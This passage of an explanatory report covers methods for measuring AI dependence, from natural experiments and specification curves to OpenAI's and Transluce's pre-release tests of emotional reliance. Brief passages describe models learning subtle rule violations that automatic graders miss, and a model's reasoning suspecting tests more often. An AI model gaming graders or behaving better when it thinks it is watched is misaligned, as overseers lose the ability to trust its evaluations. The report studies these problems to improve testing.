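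Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 was a larger natural experiment. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared the change in software developers' productivity in Italy with that in other countries, which removes the effect of anything that happened everywhere at once. Productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban. Some Italians probably got around the ban with VPNs, so the loss for those without access may have been larger. If 30% did so and lost nothing, the average loss for the others would have been 8.7% / 0.7, or about 12%.

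The fall in productivity after the ban shows that ChatGPT was useful to the developers, but not that they had lost a skill. A ban on email would presumably reduce productivity too, even if nobody had lost a skill.

### People who drop out

Random assignment makes groups similar only at the start of a trial. If a chatbot makes 50 people miserable and they drop out, the remaining participants will look fine.

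Dropout can be even worse in studies without random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year and linked sustained AI companionship to lower well-being. Of the 1,182 people who took the first survey, only 439 took the second. The researchers adjusted for this with a model of who returns, but nobody can fully check such a model without follow-up data from the people who left.

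In the phone experiment, only 5.6% of participants dropped out after learning which treatment they would get. Allcott and colleagues kept dropout low partly by requiring two surveys first, so that people likely to quit did so before the treatments began. They also told participants that leaving later could damage the study, and let them leave before continuing.

Researchers can test how much dropout might matter. Suppose 90% of the comparison group finishes a trial but only 85% of the chatbot group does. To make the rates equal, the researchers remove the loneliest 5.6% of the comparison group's finishers. Then they start again from the full group and remove the least lonely 5.6% instead. If the chatbot group is lonelier in both comparisons, the difference in dropout probably doesn't explain the result. Fréget and colleagues planned a check of this kind, known as Lee bounds.

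Trials can also lose the most dependent people at recruitment. To join Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who couldn't bear to do without it would probably have refused, so we can learn little about them from the trial.

### Participants who guess the hypothesis

People who have just given up AI for two weeks can guess that researchers expect them to feel better, and may answer accordingly. Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by having the comparison group also give up AI, but for only one day. Both groups then had similar reasons to expect a benefit, although two weeks without AI could still raise expectations more than one day would.

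Researchers can hide their hypothesis from participants more easily when everyone uses a chatbot and only its behaviour differs. Each participant in Kirk and colleagues' trial used only one version, so they had little basis for guessing whether theirs was unusually warm. A company comparing two models has the same advantage.

Records of behaviour also help, since changing one's AI use for three months takes more effort than changing an answer on a questionnaire. In the French trial, however, participants themselves reported even the number of dinners they ate alone. Those who believed that AI is isolating might have remembered more of them.

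### When the average hides the harm

A chatbot could leave most people unaffected and seriously harm a few. If it made 2% of users lonelier by one standard deviation and had no effect on anyone else, average loneliness would rise by only 0.02 standard deviations. A simple trial would need about 39,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that increase. Average loneliness could even fall if the chatbot made everyone else slightly less lonely.

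Researchers can look for larger effects in groups that seem vulnerable, but if they try enough groups, they will find an effect in one by chance. Fréget and colleagues therefore named their groups in advance, including people who were already lonely and people who worked from home.

Counting serious events can be more efficient than comparing averages. If 1% of students in the comparison group and 3% in the chatbot group stopped attending classes, a trial with about 770 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

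## Keeping analysis choices from deciding the result

Researchers with good data on AI use still have to choose which outcome and measure of use to analyse, whom to exclude and what to adjust for. Several options are usually defensible, and the choice between them can determine whether a study finds harm.

### How four choices become 144 analyses

Suppose a team has survey answers and usage logs from 1,000 chatbot users and wants to know whether heavier use goes with worse mental health.

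| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Outcome (3) | Loneliness; depression; life satisfaction |
| Measure of use (4) | Hours; messages; days of use; share of use at night |
| Exclusions (3) | Nobody; people who failed an attention check; people who hardly used the chatbot |
| Adjustments (4) | None; age and sex; those plus income; all of those plus earlier mental health |

Any option can go with any other, so there are 3 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 144 possible analyses. Even if chatbot use had no connection with mental health, the team should expect 5% of the 144 analyses, or about 7, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. Roughly half of those would suggest harm and the other half benefit.

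Seven is the average number of false positives over many such studies. All 144 analyses use the same people, and lonely people are often depressed too, so the results tend to rise and fall together. Many studies would therefore have no false positives, and an unlucky one might have fifty. If the analyses were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 99.9%. This much overlap lowers the chance, but it is still well above 5%.

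Analysis choices can decide a result even when nobody cheats. A researcher who finds no effect may notice that some participants hardly used the chatbot, exclude them for a good reason, and stop analyzing the data once the result makes sense. If the first result had fitted their theory, they might never have looked for people to exclude.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 144 tests, the threshold becomes about 0.035%, and the team would need a correlation of about 0.11 instead of 0.06. This threshold is too strict for tests that overlap this much, so the team would miss some real effects. The correction also works only if the team reports how many analyses it tried.

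### Specification curves

Instead of picking one analysis, researchers can report all of them. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, call each complete set of choices a specification, so the example above has 144. The method has three steps:

1. List every defensible option for each choice, and every combination of them.
2. Run all the combinations and plot the results from lowest to highest. A panel under the curve shows which choices produced each result, so readers can see, for example, that all the harmful results came from one measure of use.
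3. Test the curve as a whole. Researchers create data in which they know there is no effect, run every specification on them, and repeat this hundreds of times. They then check how often these curves are as extreme as the real one.

Researchers can create data in which the technology has no effect. For a randomised trial, they can shuffle the record of who got which chatbot. For a survey, they can subtract the estimated effect of technology from each person's well-being score and then resample the people.

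*Improving Transparency* describes how Simonsohn and colleagues applied the method to a study that found that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. Most of the 1,728 reasonable specifications they identified gave an effect in the same direction as the original study, but few of these effects were statistically significant, and the curve as a whole was consistent with chance.

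### Screens and potatoes

The finding that technology use explains at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' well-being came from specification curves that Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski published in 2019. They used two American surveys and one British one. The British survey shows how quickly choices multiply. It had 24 well-being questions for adolescents and 25 for their parents, and researchers before them had averaged such questions in many different combinations. With six measures of technology use, and with or without adjustments, the number of specifications was:

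6 × (2²⁴ + 2²⁵ − 2) × 2 = 603,979,752

They ran 20,004 of these. The results below are standardised, so −0.035 means that adolescents whose technology use was one standard deviation higher had well-being 0.035 standard deviations lower.

| Survey | Possible specifications | Median, all technology | Median, social media only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth Risk and Behaviour Survey (US) | 372 | −0.035 | Not measured separately |
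| Monitoring the Future (US) | 40,966 | −0.005 | −0.031 |
| Millennium Cohort Study (UK) | 603,979,752 | −0.032 | −0.056 |

In each survey, none of the 500 curves simulated with no effect had a median as large as the real curve's, so the association was unlikely to be due to chance. But it was tiny. An association of −0.035 would move an average teenager from the 50th percentile of well-being to about the 49th.

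Orben and Przybylski concluded that the association was probably too small to justify changing policy. Their figure of 0.4% is the highest of the three surveys' medians, so some analysis choices produced higher figures. The median for social media in the British survey was 0.9%.

For comparison, they ran the same analysis on other things in the surveys. In the Youth Risk and Behaviour Survey, the association between eating potatoes and lower well-being was 0.86 times as large as the association for technology use. In the British survey, the association for wearing glasses was 1.45 times as large as that for technology use.

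The comparison with potatoes made headlines, but other comparisons sound much more alarming. In the British survey, technology's association with well-being was about as large as that of binge drinking or being arrested. The ratios also vary widely between surveys. Eating breakfast had an association 2.4 times as large as technology's in one American survey and 31 times as large in the other, mainly because technology's own association was close to zero in the second. The potato comparison does show that correlations of this size are easy to find in large surveys.

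### The case for a larger effect

In *Why Some Researchers Think I'm Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that the comparison misled people. It covered all digital media and combined boys and girls, yet many news outlets reported that social media was no worse than potatoes. Haidt adds that the paper's own figures for social media were several times larger. That is true of Monitoring the Future, where the figure was six times as large, but not of the British survey, where it was less than twice as large.

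In 2022 Jean Twenge, Haidt and colleagues re-ran the method on the same surveys. They reproduced the original results with the original settings, so a coding error didn't explain the disagreement. They then analysed social media separately from television and other screens, and girls separately from boys. They also stopped adjusting for things that technology use might itself affect, and gave each well-being questionnaire equal weight so that one with many subscales couldn't dominate the curve.

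For girls, the median associations between social media use and mental health were now between −0.11 and −0.24. At −0.24, an average girl would move from the 50th percentile for mental health to about the 41st. These associations were stronger than those for binge drinking, sexual assault, obesity and hard drug use. The lecture slides *Social media and mental health* summarise the result as −0.20 for girls and −0.04 for boys.

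These objections are serious. Averaging girls' Instagram use with boys' television viewing is a poor way to test whether Instagram harms girls. More recent evidence also supports analyzing the activities separately, since an average would hide the differences between them. *Massive analysis of longitudinal data* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review that consistently linked social media with worse outcomes for young people, while video games might slightly improve some mental skills.

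But the new analysis also has limits. Twenge and Haidt chose the new settings after they had argued that social media was harmful and after the original results were public. The data still can't show whether social media made girls unhappy or unhappy girls used it more. And although the correlation is stronger for social media than for binge drinking, that doesn't mean social media does more damage.

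Haidt says the two sides have since converged on a correlation of about 0.15 to 0.20 between social media use and poor mental health. They still disagree about what it means. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue that the harm is large enough to change the mental health of whole populations.

### What a specification curve can't settle

Both teams ran specification curve analyses on the same data, but their results differed because they disagreed about which analyses to include. A specification curve shows how much the result depends on the analysis choices, but researchers need other evidence to decide which choices measure the right thing.

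*A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) shows how badly a specification curve can mislead. Five yes-or-no choices produce 32 specifications. If one option is clearly better for each choice, only one of the 32 (3%) is fully justified. The median result then mostly reflects the 31 weaker ones, although the number of specifications makes the analysis look thorough.

They also criticize Orben and Przybylski for using short well-being measures. They estimate that if a 25-question scale has a reliability of 0.80, a single question from it has a reliability of only 0.14, which would shrink a correlation of −0.10 to about −0.04. They are right that short measures can weaken correlations, but they seem to exaggerate how much this mattered here. They say the curve included more than 15,000 measures of one to four questions, which matches the number of ways to pick that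 few questions from 25. But the British analysis used only 1,667 well-being measures, and 49 of them were single questions.

Adjusting for other factors is a harder problem. In the British survey, the median association was −0.068 without adjustments and −0.005 with them. One explanation is that family problems cause both heavy technology use and unhappiness, so adjusting for them removes a false association. Sewall and Parry (2024) use simulations in *Social media and youth mental health* to show that ignoring such factors can bias conclusions.

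The other explanation is that the adjustments removed some of the harm. Suppose chatbots keep students awake and lack of sleep makes them depressed. A researcher who compares only students with equal sleep will miss this harm. In their commentary *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020) raised this objection to a later study by Orben and Przybylski that made similar adjustments. That study adjusted for negative attitudes to school, which included how often pupils felt unhappy there, so it partly adjusted for well-being, the outcome it was measuring.

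The curve looks the same under both explanations, so researchers have to choose between them using what they know about families, sleep and technology, preferably with measurements from before the technology use began.

A study of AI dependence would repeat these mistakes if it put compulsive use, emotional attachment and overreliance on one curve, or mixed companion chats with coding. Each kind of dependence needs its own curve, and that curve should include only options that plausibly measure the same thing.

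### Small averages and serious harm

Chatbot use can seriously harm a few people even when its average effect is small and it explains little of the variation in well-being. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 students use a chatbot compulsively. They spend two standard deviations more time on it than other students, and this lowers their well-being by a full standard deviation. The chatbot has no effect on anyone else. The correlation between hours of use and well-being would then be about −0.04, and hours of use would explain about 0.14% of the variation in well-being. That is about a third of the 0.4% that Orben and Przybylski considered too small to matter.

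A trivial effect on everyone could produce the same 0.14%, so the figure is not evidence of hidden harm either. Noise in self-reported time also lowers it. Researchers should therefore also report how many people have a bad outcome at each level of use. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, a study of 1,195 young people in Melbourne, did this. It estimated that about 6 more in every 100 adolescents had high depressive symptoms a year later if they used social media for over two hours a day rather than under one. The researchers called this a small increase, but a parent or a health service might disagree.

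### Choosing before seeing the results

Researchers can also limit their own freedom by making the choices before they know which ones give the result they want.

Researchers usually keep analysis choices from deciding the result by preregistering a dated plan that gives the hypotheses, main outcome, exclusions and analysis. They can still explore the data afterwards, but readers can tell which results they predicted. A vague plan such as "We will test whether AI use affects well-being" achieves little, because it allows all 144 analyses in the example. A plan that includes the analysis code allows only one.

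Preregistration is less convincing when researchers could already have looked at the data. *Improving Transparency* makes this point about public surveys, and it applies even more to AI companies, whose staff may see usage figures every day. Preregistration also doesn't ensure that the chosen analysis is good.

In a registered report, a journal reviews the study plan before the researchers collect data and agrees to publish the results whatever they are, including a finding of no effect. Reviewers can catch a bad measure while there is still time to replace it.

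Held-out data let researchers explore freely without mistaking chance patterns for real ones. A company could lock away the records of half its users, look for patterns in the other half, then test the most promising ones once on the locked half. It should split the data by user, because splitting by conversation would put the same people in both halves, and a pattern peculiar to a few heavy users could pass the test.

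In a blinded analysis, the analysts finish their code before they know which group is which. A colleague could label two chatbots A and B and reveal which is the new model only after the team has settled its exclusions and adjustments. The team then couldn't choose which users to exclude to make the new model look safer.

### A study that used several of these safeguards

In *Screens, teens, and psychological well-being*, Orben and Przybylski (2019) combined preregistration with held-out data. They studied 17,247 adolescents who had kept time-use diaries, recording what they were doing in each short part of a particular day.

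They first explored Irish and American data with 88 specifications. Sixteen showed a significant negative association and none showed a positive one. In the American data, weekend screen use in the hour before bed had a median association of −0.13 with well-being, a result that could have been reported as the main finding.

They used these results and earlier research to write five hypotheses, which they preregistered before researchers could get the British data. They decided in advance that a correlation weaker than 0.10, which would explain less than 1% of the variation, would be too small to matter in practice.

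| Hypothesis | Result in the British data |
|---|---|
| More self-reported screen time goes with lower well-being | Supported (−0.08), but smaller than the threshold |
| More screen time in the diaries goes with lower well-being | Supported (−0.02), but smaller than the threshold |
| Screen use in the 30 minutes before bed on weekdays goes with lower well-being | Not supported; slightly positive (0.03) |
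| Screen use in the hour before bed on weekdays goes with lower well-being | Not supported |
| The association is stronger without adjustments | Not supported |

The weekend bedtime result didn't replicate either, and was slightly positive (0.03) in the new British data. Without that data, Orben and Przybylski might have reported a danger based on a result they couldn't reproduce.

The study's findings can still be disputed. Orben acknowledges changing the preregistered plan, for example by using simple regressions instead of a more complex model. The range of uncertainty around the effect of self-reported screen time also included values slightly above the threshold.

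Twenge and colleagues objected that 80% of the measures recorded only whether adolescents had used a screen, not for how long, and that the analysis tested only for straight-line associations. In the Irish data, 12.0% of heavy users had adjustment problems on the weekday measure, compared with 6.4% of light users. If Twenge and colleagues are right, preregistration committed Orben and Przybylski to weak measures. A registered report would have given critics a chance to raise these objections before the results were known.

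### What to fix in advance when measuring AI dependence

Researchers should name each study's main outcome, adjustments and subgroups beforehand. Research on AI dependence involves further choices that could easily change the result.

Researchers have no agreed definition of a heavy user. The Melbourne study's highest group used social media for more than two hours a day, while the World Happiness Report (2026) set the threshold for heavy use at five hours. A team that tried both thresholds and reported the more dramatic result could make almost any product look worse. Defining heavy users as the top tenth would not help track change, because that group would stay the same size even if everyone halved their use. The plan should set a fixed number of hours and state whether time counts when an AI agent is working while its user is asleep.

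The choice of observation window can change how many users are counted as dependent, even if the users themselves don't change. Suppose an affected user has a 30% chance of showing signs of dependence in any given week, independently of other weeks. A company will detect 30% of affected users if it looks at one week and 76% (1 − 0.7⁴) if it looks at four. False positives also add up. If the classifier wrongly flags a different 0.1% of unaffected users each week, it will flag about 0.4% of them over four weeks. Researchers should fix both the length and the dates of the window, since students behave differently during exams and holidays.

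The team should also name the exact version of its classifier and the score above which it flags a conversation. Otherwise it could try several thresholds and report the one that makes the new model look best. If it has to replace the classifier midway, it should run the old and new versions on the same conversations and publish both counts.

Finally, the plan needs a rule for users who leave. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are dependent, and 400 of the others get bored and quit. The share of dependent users among those who remain rises from 10% to 17%, although nobody has become more dependent. The share would fall if the worst-affected users quit, as with dropout from a trial. Researchers should keep all the original users in the analysis, try to survey those who left, and decide beforehand how to treat people they can't reach. They also need a rule for someone who deletes an account and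 opens a new one a week later, because counting that person as one user who left and one who joined would hide a possible failed attempt to quit.

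## Testing the model before release

Most of the measures so far need people who have already used a chatbot. An unreleased model has no users yet, so the company tests the model itself. It gives the model conversations in which a user shows signs of dependence, then grades the replies. This is called an offline evaluation because the conversations are fixed or simulated rather than live.

The scores measure how the chatbot behaves, not whether anyone becomes dependent on it. A model could respond well to every lonely user and still be so absorbing that people can't stop using it. Another could produce clingy messages that its users ignore.

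### OpenAI's first test of emotional reliance

OpenAI introduced its test in October 2025 in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the safety report it published with the model. The test uses a set of hard conversations, and language models grade whether the model's replies break company policy on "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT". The score is the share of replies that follow the policy, with 1 being perfect.

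Suppose a user writes that they have stopped answering their friends because the chatbot understands them better. A reply that agrees and says friends only disappoint people should fail, while one that is kind about the loneliness and suggests answering one of the friends should pass.

The August version of ChatGPT's default model scored 0.507 and the October version scored 0.976, so the share of bad replies fell by 95%, from 49.3% to 2.4%. OpenAI worked on the update with more than 170 mental health experts and reported a smaller overall reduction, 65–80%, in poor responses to people in distress.

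OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models got wrong, and warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The 49.3% therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandled half of its conversations with attached users.

Choosing conversations this way also favours the newer model. Imagine two equally good models that each fail on 10% of conversations, but never on the same ones. If a company builds its test from the old model's failures, the old model will score 0 and the new one will score 1. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges this problem with another test, where older models did badly on prompts designed to get around their own safeguards. OpenAI trained the October version to handle emotional reliance better, so much of the gain is probably real, but the scores may exaggerate it.

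### One model with two scores

Sixteen days later, OpenAI published results for its next models in the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). It included the same version of the August model for comparison, but that model's score had risen from 0.507 to 0.688, meaning that its share of bad replies had fallen by more than a third, to 31.2%. OpenAI had said that its new tests might evolve, and in later cards it advises readers not to compare scores from different cards.

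Even within one card, a small gap between scores near 1 can mean a large difference in the share of bad replies. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.945, while the October model it replaced scored 0.986. OpenAI called this a slight regression, but the share of bad replies had almost quadrupled, from 1.4% to 5.5%.

OpenAI also graded replies during A/B tests, in which some live users get the new model and others keep the old one. The online results only partly matched the offline scores.

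| Comparison | Offline test | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant with the October GPT-5 Instant | Worse (0.945 against 0.986) | Worse, with low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Instant with the August GPT-5 Instant | Better (0.945 against 0.688) | Better |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking with GPT-5 Thinking | Worse (0.785 against 0.812) | Better, with high confidence |

The offline and live results for GPT-5.1 Thinking may differ because of chance in the offline test, where the gap was small. But both results could also be right. The offline conversations are usually very long, and their earlier turns contain bad replies from older models. They therefore test whether a model can recover after a conversation has gone wrong, not whether it behaves well in an ordinary chat. The offline test may be closer to the experience of someone with a long, intense attachment, and the live results closer to everyone else's.

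Bad replies are so rare that live tests need many conversations to detect a change. If a new model doubled the rate from 1 to 2 in every 10,000 conversations, a company would need about 235,000 conversations per model for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. OpenAI said that its A/B tests were relatively small and had wide error bars. Live tests also measure only what the model said, so they are no better than the offline test at showing what happened to the user.

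The next model, GPT-5.2, improved on the offline test, according to OpenAI.

### Simulated users

In a fixed conversation, the user's messages don't depend on what the model says. By July 2026 OpenAI was also using simulated users, which respond to each of the model's messages and try to elicit bad replies. If the model flatters a simulated user early, the conversation can get steadily more intense, as it might with a real person.

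The scoring also changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that this test grades every reply and reports the share that follow the rules, while the standard tests grade only the final reply. The 2026 score of 0.953 is therefore not comparable with the 2025 score of 0.976.

A high share of acceptable replies can also sound better than it is, because people who are attached to a chatbot send it many messages. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.3%. If its bad replies were independent of each other, the chance of 20 acceptable replies in a row would be 0.953²⁰, or about 38%.

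| Model | Score on emotional reliance | Chance of 20 acceptable replies in a row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.857 | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.953 | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.985 | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.915 | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.953 | 38% |

Bad replies probably aren't independent, since a model that has started acting like a devoted partner is likely to continue. About 95% of GPT-5.6 Sol's 20-reply conversations would have no bad replies if those replies were all concentrated in a few conversations, but only 6% would have none if they were spread as evenly as possible. The published score would be the same in both cases, though a few conversations that go badly wrong could do more harm than an occasional bad reply in most conversations.

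The table also shows that newer models aren't always better. GPT-5.5 gave bad replies 8.5% of the time, nearly six times as often as GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.5 but still worse than GPT-5.4. Without a repeatable test, a company might not discover a setback like this before release.

In August 2026 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's everyday model with an updated GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the update's card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the score on emotional reliance with simulated users fell from 0.989 for the old model to 0.961 for the new one, so bad replies rose from 1.1% to 3.9%. OpenAI described the two models as largely comparable because the only statistically significant drop was on self-harm.

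If the replies were independent, about 240 per model would be enough to make a gap between 1.1% and 3.9% significant at the usual 5% level. OpenAI found no significant difference, so either it graded few replies or the bad ones were concentrated in a few conversations. Either way, the test could easily miss a real setback, so its result is weak reassurance.

OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies on emotional reliance or self-harm in its live experiments. It released the model and said it would investigate why the offline and live results differed. Live data deserve some weight, but a company that can choose between two tests after seeing both results has the same freedom as a researcher who can choose between 144 analyses. The company should decide before testing what it will do if the results disagree.

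### Replaying real conversations

Hard conversations can't show how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI estimates this before release with a method it calls deployment simulation. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI did the following:

1. It took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, using only those of people who let the company use their data to improve its models.
2. It removed the last reply from each conversation and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one.
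3. It used an automatic grader to label the new replies and calculated how many broke each policy.

OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 rewrite its own last replies, then compared the two sets. Any distortion from the simulation should affect both models, so much of it cancels out. The results estimate real rates, unlike scores on hard conversations. For example, OpenAI predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 GPT-5.6 Sol replies would break its harassment policy.

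To check the method, OpenAI compared the simulated rates for GPT-5.5 with the rates in its real conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2, which would turn a real rate of 10 in 100,000 into an estimate of 12 or about 8.3. About half of the categories had errors at least that large, and the rarest behaviours tended to have the largest. Bad replies on emotional reliance are very rare in live use, so a forecast for them could be further off.

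The factor of 1.2 measures how well the simulation reproduces a model that is already in use, which is easier than predicting a new one. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5 against what happened after release, because it had since changed the method. It says its wider research found that such forecasts are imperfect but highly correlated with later results.

OpenAI then looked for policies that the new model would break more or less often than the old one. It called a change significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 10% of the time, and it did not correct for testing several policies. If it tested 12 policies, the tests were independent, and nothing had really changed, there would be up to a 72% chance of at least one significant result and up to a 34% chance of at least two. OpenAI found two significant changes: banned sexual content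 rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad replies on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%.

A lenient threshold makes sense for spotting harm, because a false alarm leads only to an investigation. But a company that wants to announce that its new model is safer should have to meet a stricter standard.

For AI dependence, the main problem is that the simulation ends after one reply, which the real user never reads. The method therefore can't show whether a warmer model would lead Deniz, the invented user with an AI companion, to return for longer the next evening. All his earlier messages were also responses to the old model.

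### Tests for teenagers

OpenAI first published separate scores for users under 18 in the August 2026 card. It has stricter rules for these users. The model should not take part in romantic role-play with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 0.921 on emotional reliance, against 0.937 for the model it replaced. Emotional reliance was the only one of six categories in which the score fell. OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences, although the score on eating disorders rose from 0.635 to 0.808. At the usual 5% level, a rise that large would be significant with just over 50 independent conversations per model. Either these tests are very small or OpenAI used a much stricter standard, so the fall of 0.016 on emotional reliance is almost no evidence of a real change.

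OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories for teenagers and on emotional reliance with simulated users. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol also did better on the teenage tests, but it didn't differ significantly from GPT-5.6 Sol with simulated users. OpenAI has kept both kinds of test in later cards, including the one for an October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

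Outside testers can judge a model much more harshly than its developer does. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reported that the advocacy group Common Sense Media had tested the teenage version of ChatGPT and found that it failed in five key areas. This is consistent with OpenAI's results, because a model can do better than its predecessor on every test and still not be good enough for a 13-year-old. Scores out of 1 don't show what score would be good enough.

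### An independent test

Companies write their own policies and tests, so their scores can't be compared. Outside researchers can give every company's models the same test. In August 2026 the research group Transluce published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model versions from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

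The simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. More than 30 clinical experts helped define 14 behaviours, and automated judges checked the replies for them. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5.

Transluce did several things that would also improve tests of emotional reliance. It used human labels to check the simulated users and the judges. It made the simulations more realistic using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to their chatbots. It also published the transcripts and over a million of the judges' decisions so others can look for mistakes.

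The companies also let Transluce compare their chatbot apps with the interface for software developers, which most outside testers use. The apps had banners pointing to sources of help but were otherwise not generally safer. Without this comparison, a company could dismiss any bad result by saying its real product has better safeguards.

But Transluce tested responses to crises, and dependence often doesn't look like a crisis. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) noted that most tests in the field had focused on emergencies. OpenAI's new benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, adds everyday matters such as stress and difficult relationships. A good test of emotional reliance would need even subtler cases, such as a user who chats pleasantly every evening and mentions one week that they have skipped dinner with a friend again.

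Transluce found that many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated a troubling situation as a practical task, such as helping someone write farewell notes. Testers could look for the equivalent in dependence, which might be helping a user write a polite excuse to a friend so that they can stay in and chat with the model. Each reply would be useful and inoffensive, and a grader looking for declarations of love would pass it.

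### How a good score can mislead

Companies use these tests to improve their models, which can make the tests less informative. If OpenAI trains a model on conversations much like those in its test, the score will rise even if the model behaves no better in other conversations. OpenAI built its safety rules for teenagers into GPT-6 Astra's training, which is sensible but makes it more important to test the model on unfamiliar cases. OpenAI did this for malicious prompts by taking half of the test prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to create training data. It could do the same for emotional reliance by having a separate team write test conversations that the people training the model never see.

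Automatic graders cause a related problem. A grader and the model it grades may have learned from similar data and the same written policy, so they may overlook the same things. Suppose that a grader catches 90% of blatant violations, such as telling a user to drop their friends, but only 20% of subtle ones, such as always finding a reason to keep talking. Training against this grader could replace blatant violations with subtle ones:

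| Per 100 replies | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant violations | 8 | 1 |
| Subtle violations | 2 | 9 |
| Violations the grader catches | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| Score | 0.924 | 0.973 |

The score improves a lot, but both models break the rules ten times in every 100 replies. Clinicians would have to read a random sample of the replies that passed to detect this, because any violations the grader missed would be among them.

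Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed signs of this suspicion in 8.8% of cases, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.75% in the original work. Coding tasks don't show how often models would recognise that a lonely user is simulated, but the trend is worrying, and a simulated user who brings up one warning sign after another would be easy to spot.

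Simulated users differ from real ones in other ways too. OpenAI's simulated users try to get bad replies, which most attached people don't do, so the test may be harsher than real use. It may also be too easy, because simulated users don't have months of shared jokes and confidences with the chatbot and won't be upset if it is cold. Researchers could check how much these differences matter by asking people with AI companions to donate conversations, then comparing how models rank on the donated and simulated conversations.

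These tests also cover only emotional reliance, which is one part of AI dependence. They would reveal little about Owen, the analyst who passes on a chatbot's calculations unchecked. A test for his case would need planted errors. The tests might miss the problem of Marta, who can't stop role-playing, because every reply she gets could be acceptable.

### The missing link to dependence

The labs have a good case for testing models anyway. A company can run thousands of simulated conversations before a release and repeat them after every change. It can test two models on the same simulated users, which is impossible with real people because no two have the same conversation. Nobody gets hurt if a model does badly. Evidence from real users would take months to collect, and millions of people might talk to a harmful model in that time.

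The tests also measure the model's behaviour, which the company can change. OpenAI can't make its users less lonely before they open ChatGPT, but it can stop ChatGPT from telling them that they don't need anyone else. A chatbot's behaviour also affects people. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer versions of a model caused more attachment than colder ones.

In that trial, the warmer versions had no detectable effect on well-being, so a change that reduces attachment won't necessarily reduce harm. Attachment also peaked with a moderately warm version, so a test that catches only extreme replies could give a good score to the version people become most attached to.

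OpenAI's scores come with no evidence that users of higher-scoring models are less likely to become dependent. The tests have some content validity, because experts helped define good and bad replies, but nobody has shown predictive validity. It is therefore unclear how much dependence the rise from 0.507 to 0.976 prevented, if any.

A company could test whether a new model makes users more dependent than the old one by keeping some users, chosen at random from volunteers, on the old model for a few months after the release. Nobody would get a worse chatbot than they already had. The company would then compare how many people in each group had tried and failed to cut down their use, lost sleep or stopped seeing friends. A few thousand people would be enough to detect even a small difference in a dependence score, and ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users.

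One such trial wouldn't be enough, because new models differ from old ones in many ways besides their emotional reliance scores. A faster or cleverer chatbot might be harder to stop using, whatever its score. But after several releases, the company could see whether bigger improvements in the score went with bigger falls in dependence. If they didn't, it would need a different test.

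## What a lab should report at deployment

Tests before release can't show whether a new model makes people more dependent. A company should therefore publish its test results and add evidence from users as it arrives, with enough detail for others to check both.

### What a company can know, and when

On release day, a company can report how the model behaves in simulated conversations. It can also report how often volunteers accepted planted errors when they tried the model before release.

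After about eight weeks, the lab can compare users it randomly assigned to the new model with those it assigned to the old one. It can also estimate how many users are affected, after correcting for its classifier's mistakes. Failed attempts to cut down, functional impairment and loss of skill take months to measure.

For each result, readers need the definition, the sample, the known error rates, the uncertainty interval and any changes in method since the last report. The lab should also set an action limit, the result that would make it act, and publish that limit before it sees the data.

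Companies usually treat a change as a problem only if it is statistically significant. This rewards them for running small studies, which rarely find significant changes. A better rule would require a company to act whenever its uncertainty interval includes a serious increase in dependence. Small studies have wide intervals, so companies would have a reason to run bigger ones.

### A specimen report

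The company Northmere, its models Larkspur 3 and Larkspur 4, and all the figures in the next three tables are invented. Differences are in percentage points unless a table gives another unit, and brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

**Invented example: release day**

| | Emotional reliance | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Share of simulated conversations with at least one reply that breaks the company's policy | Share of people who accept a planted mistake |
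| Sample | 2,000 conversations per model | 400 people per model, each with one mistake in 20 tasks |
| Larkspur 3 (old) | 4.2% | 38% |
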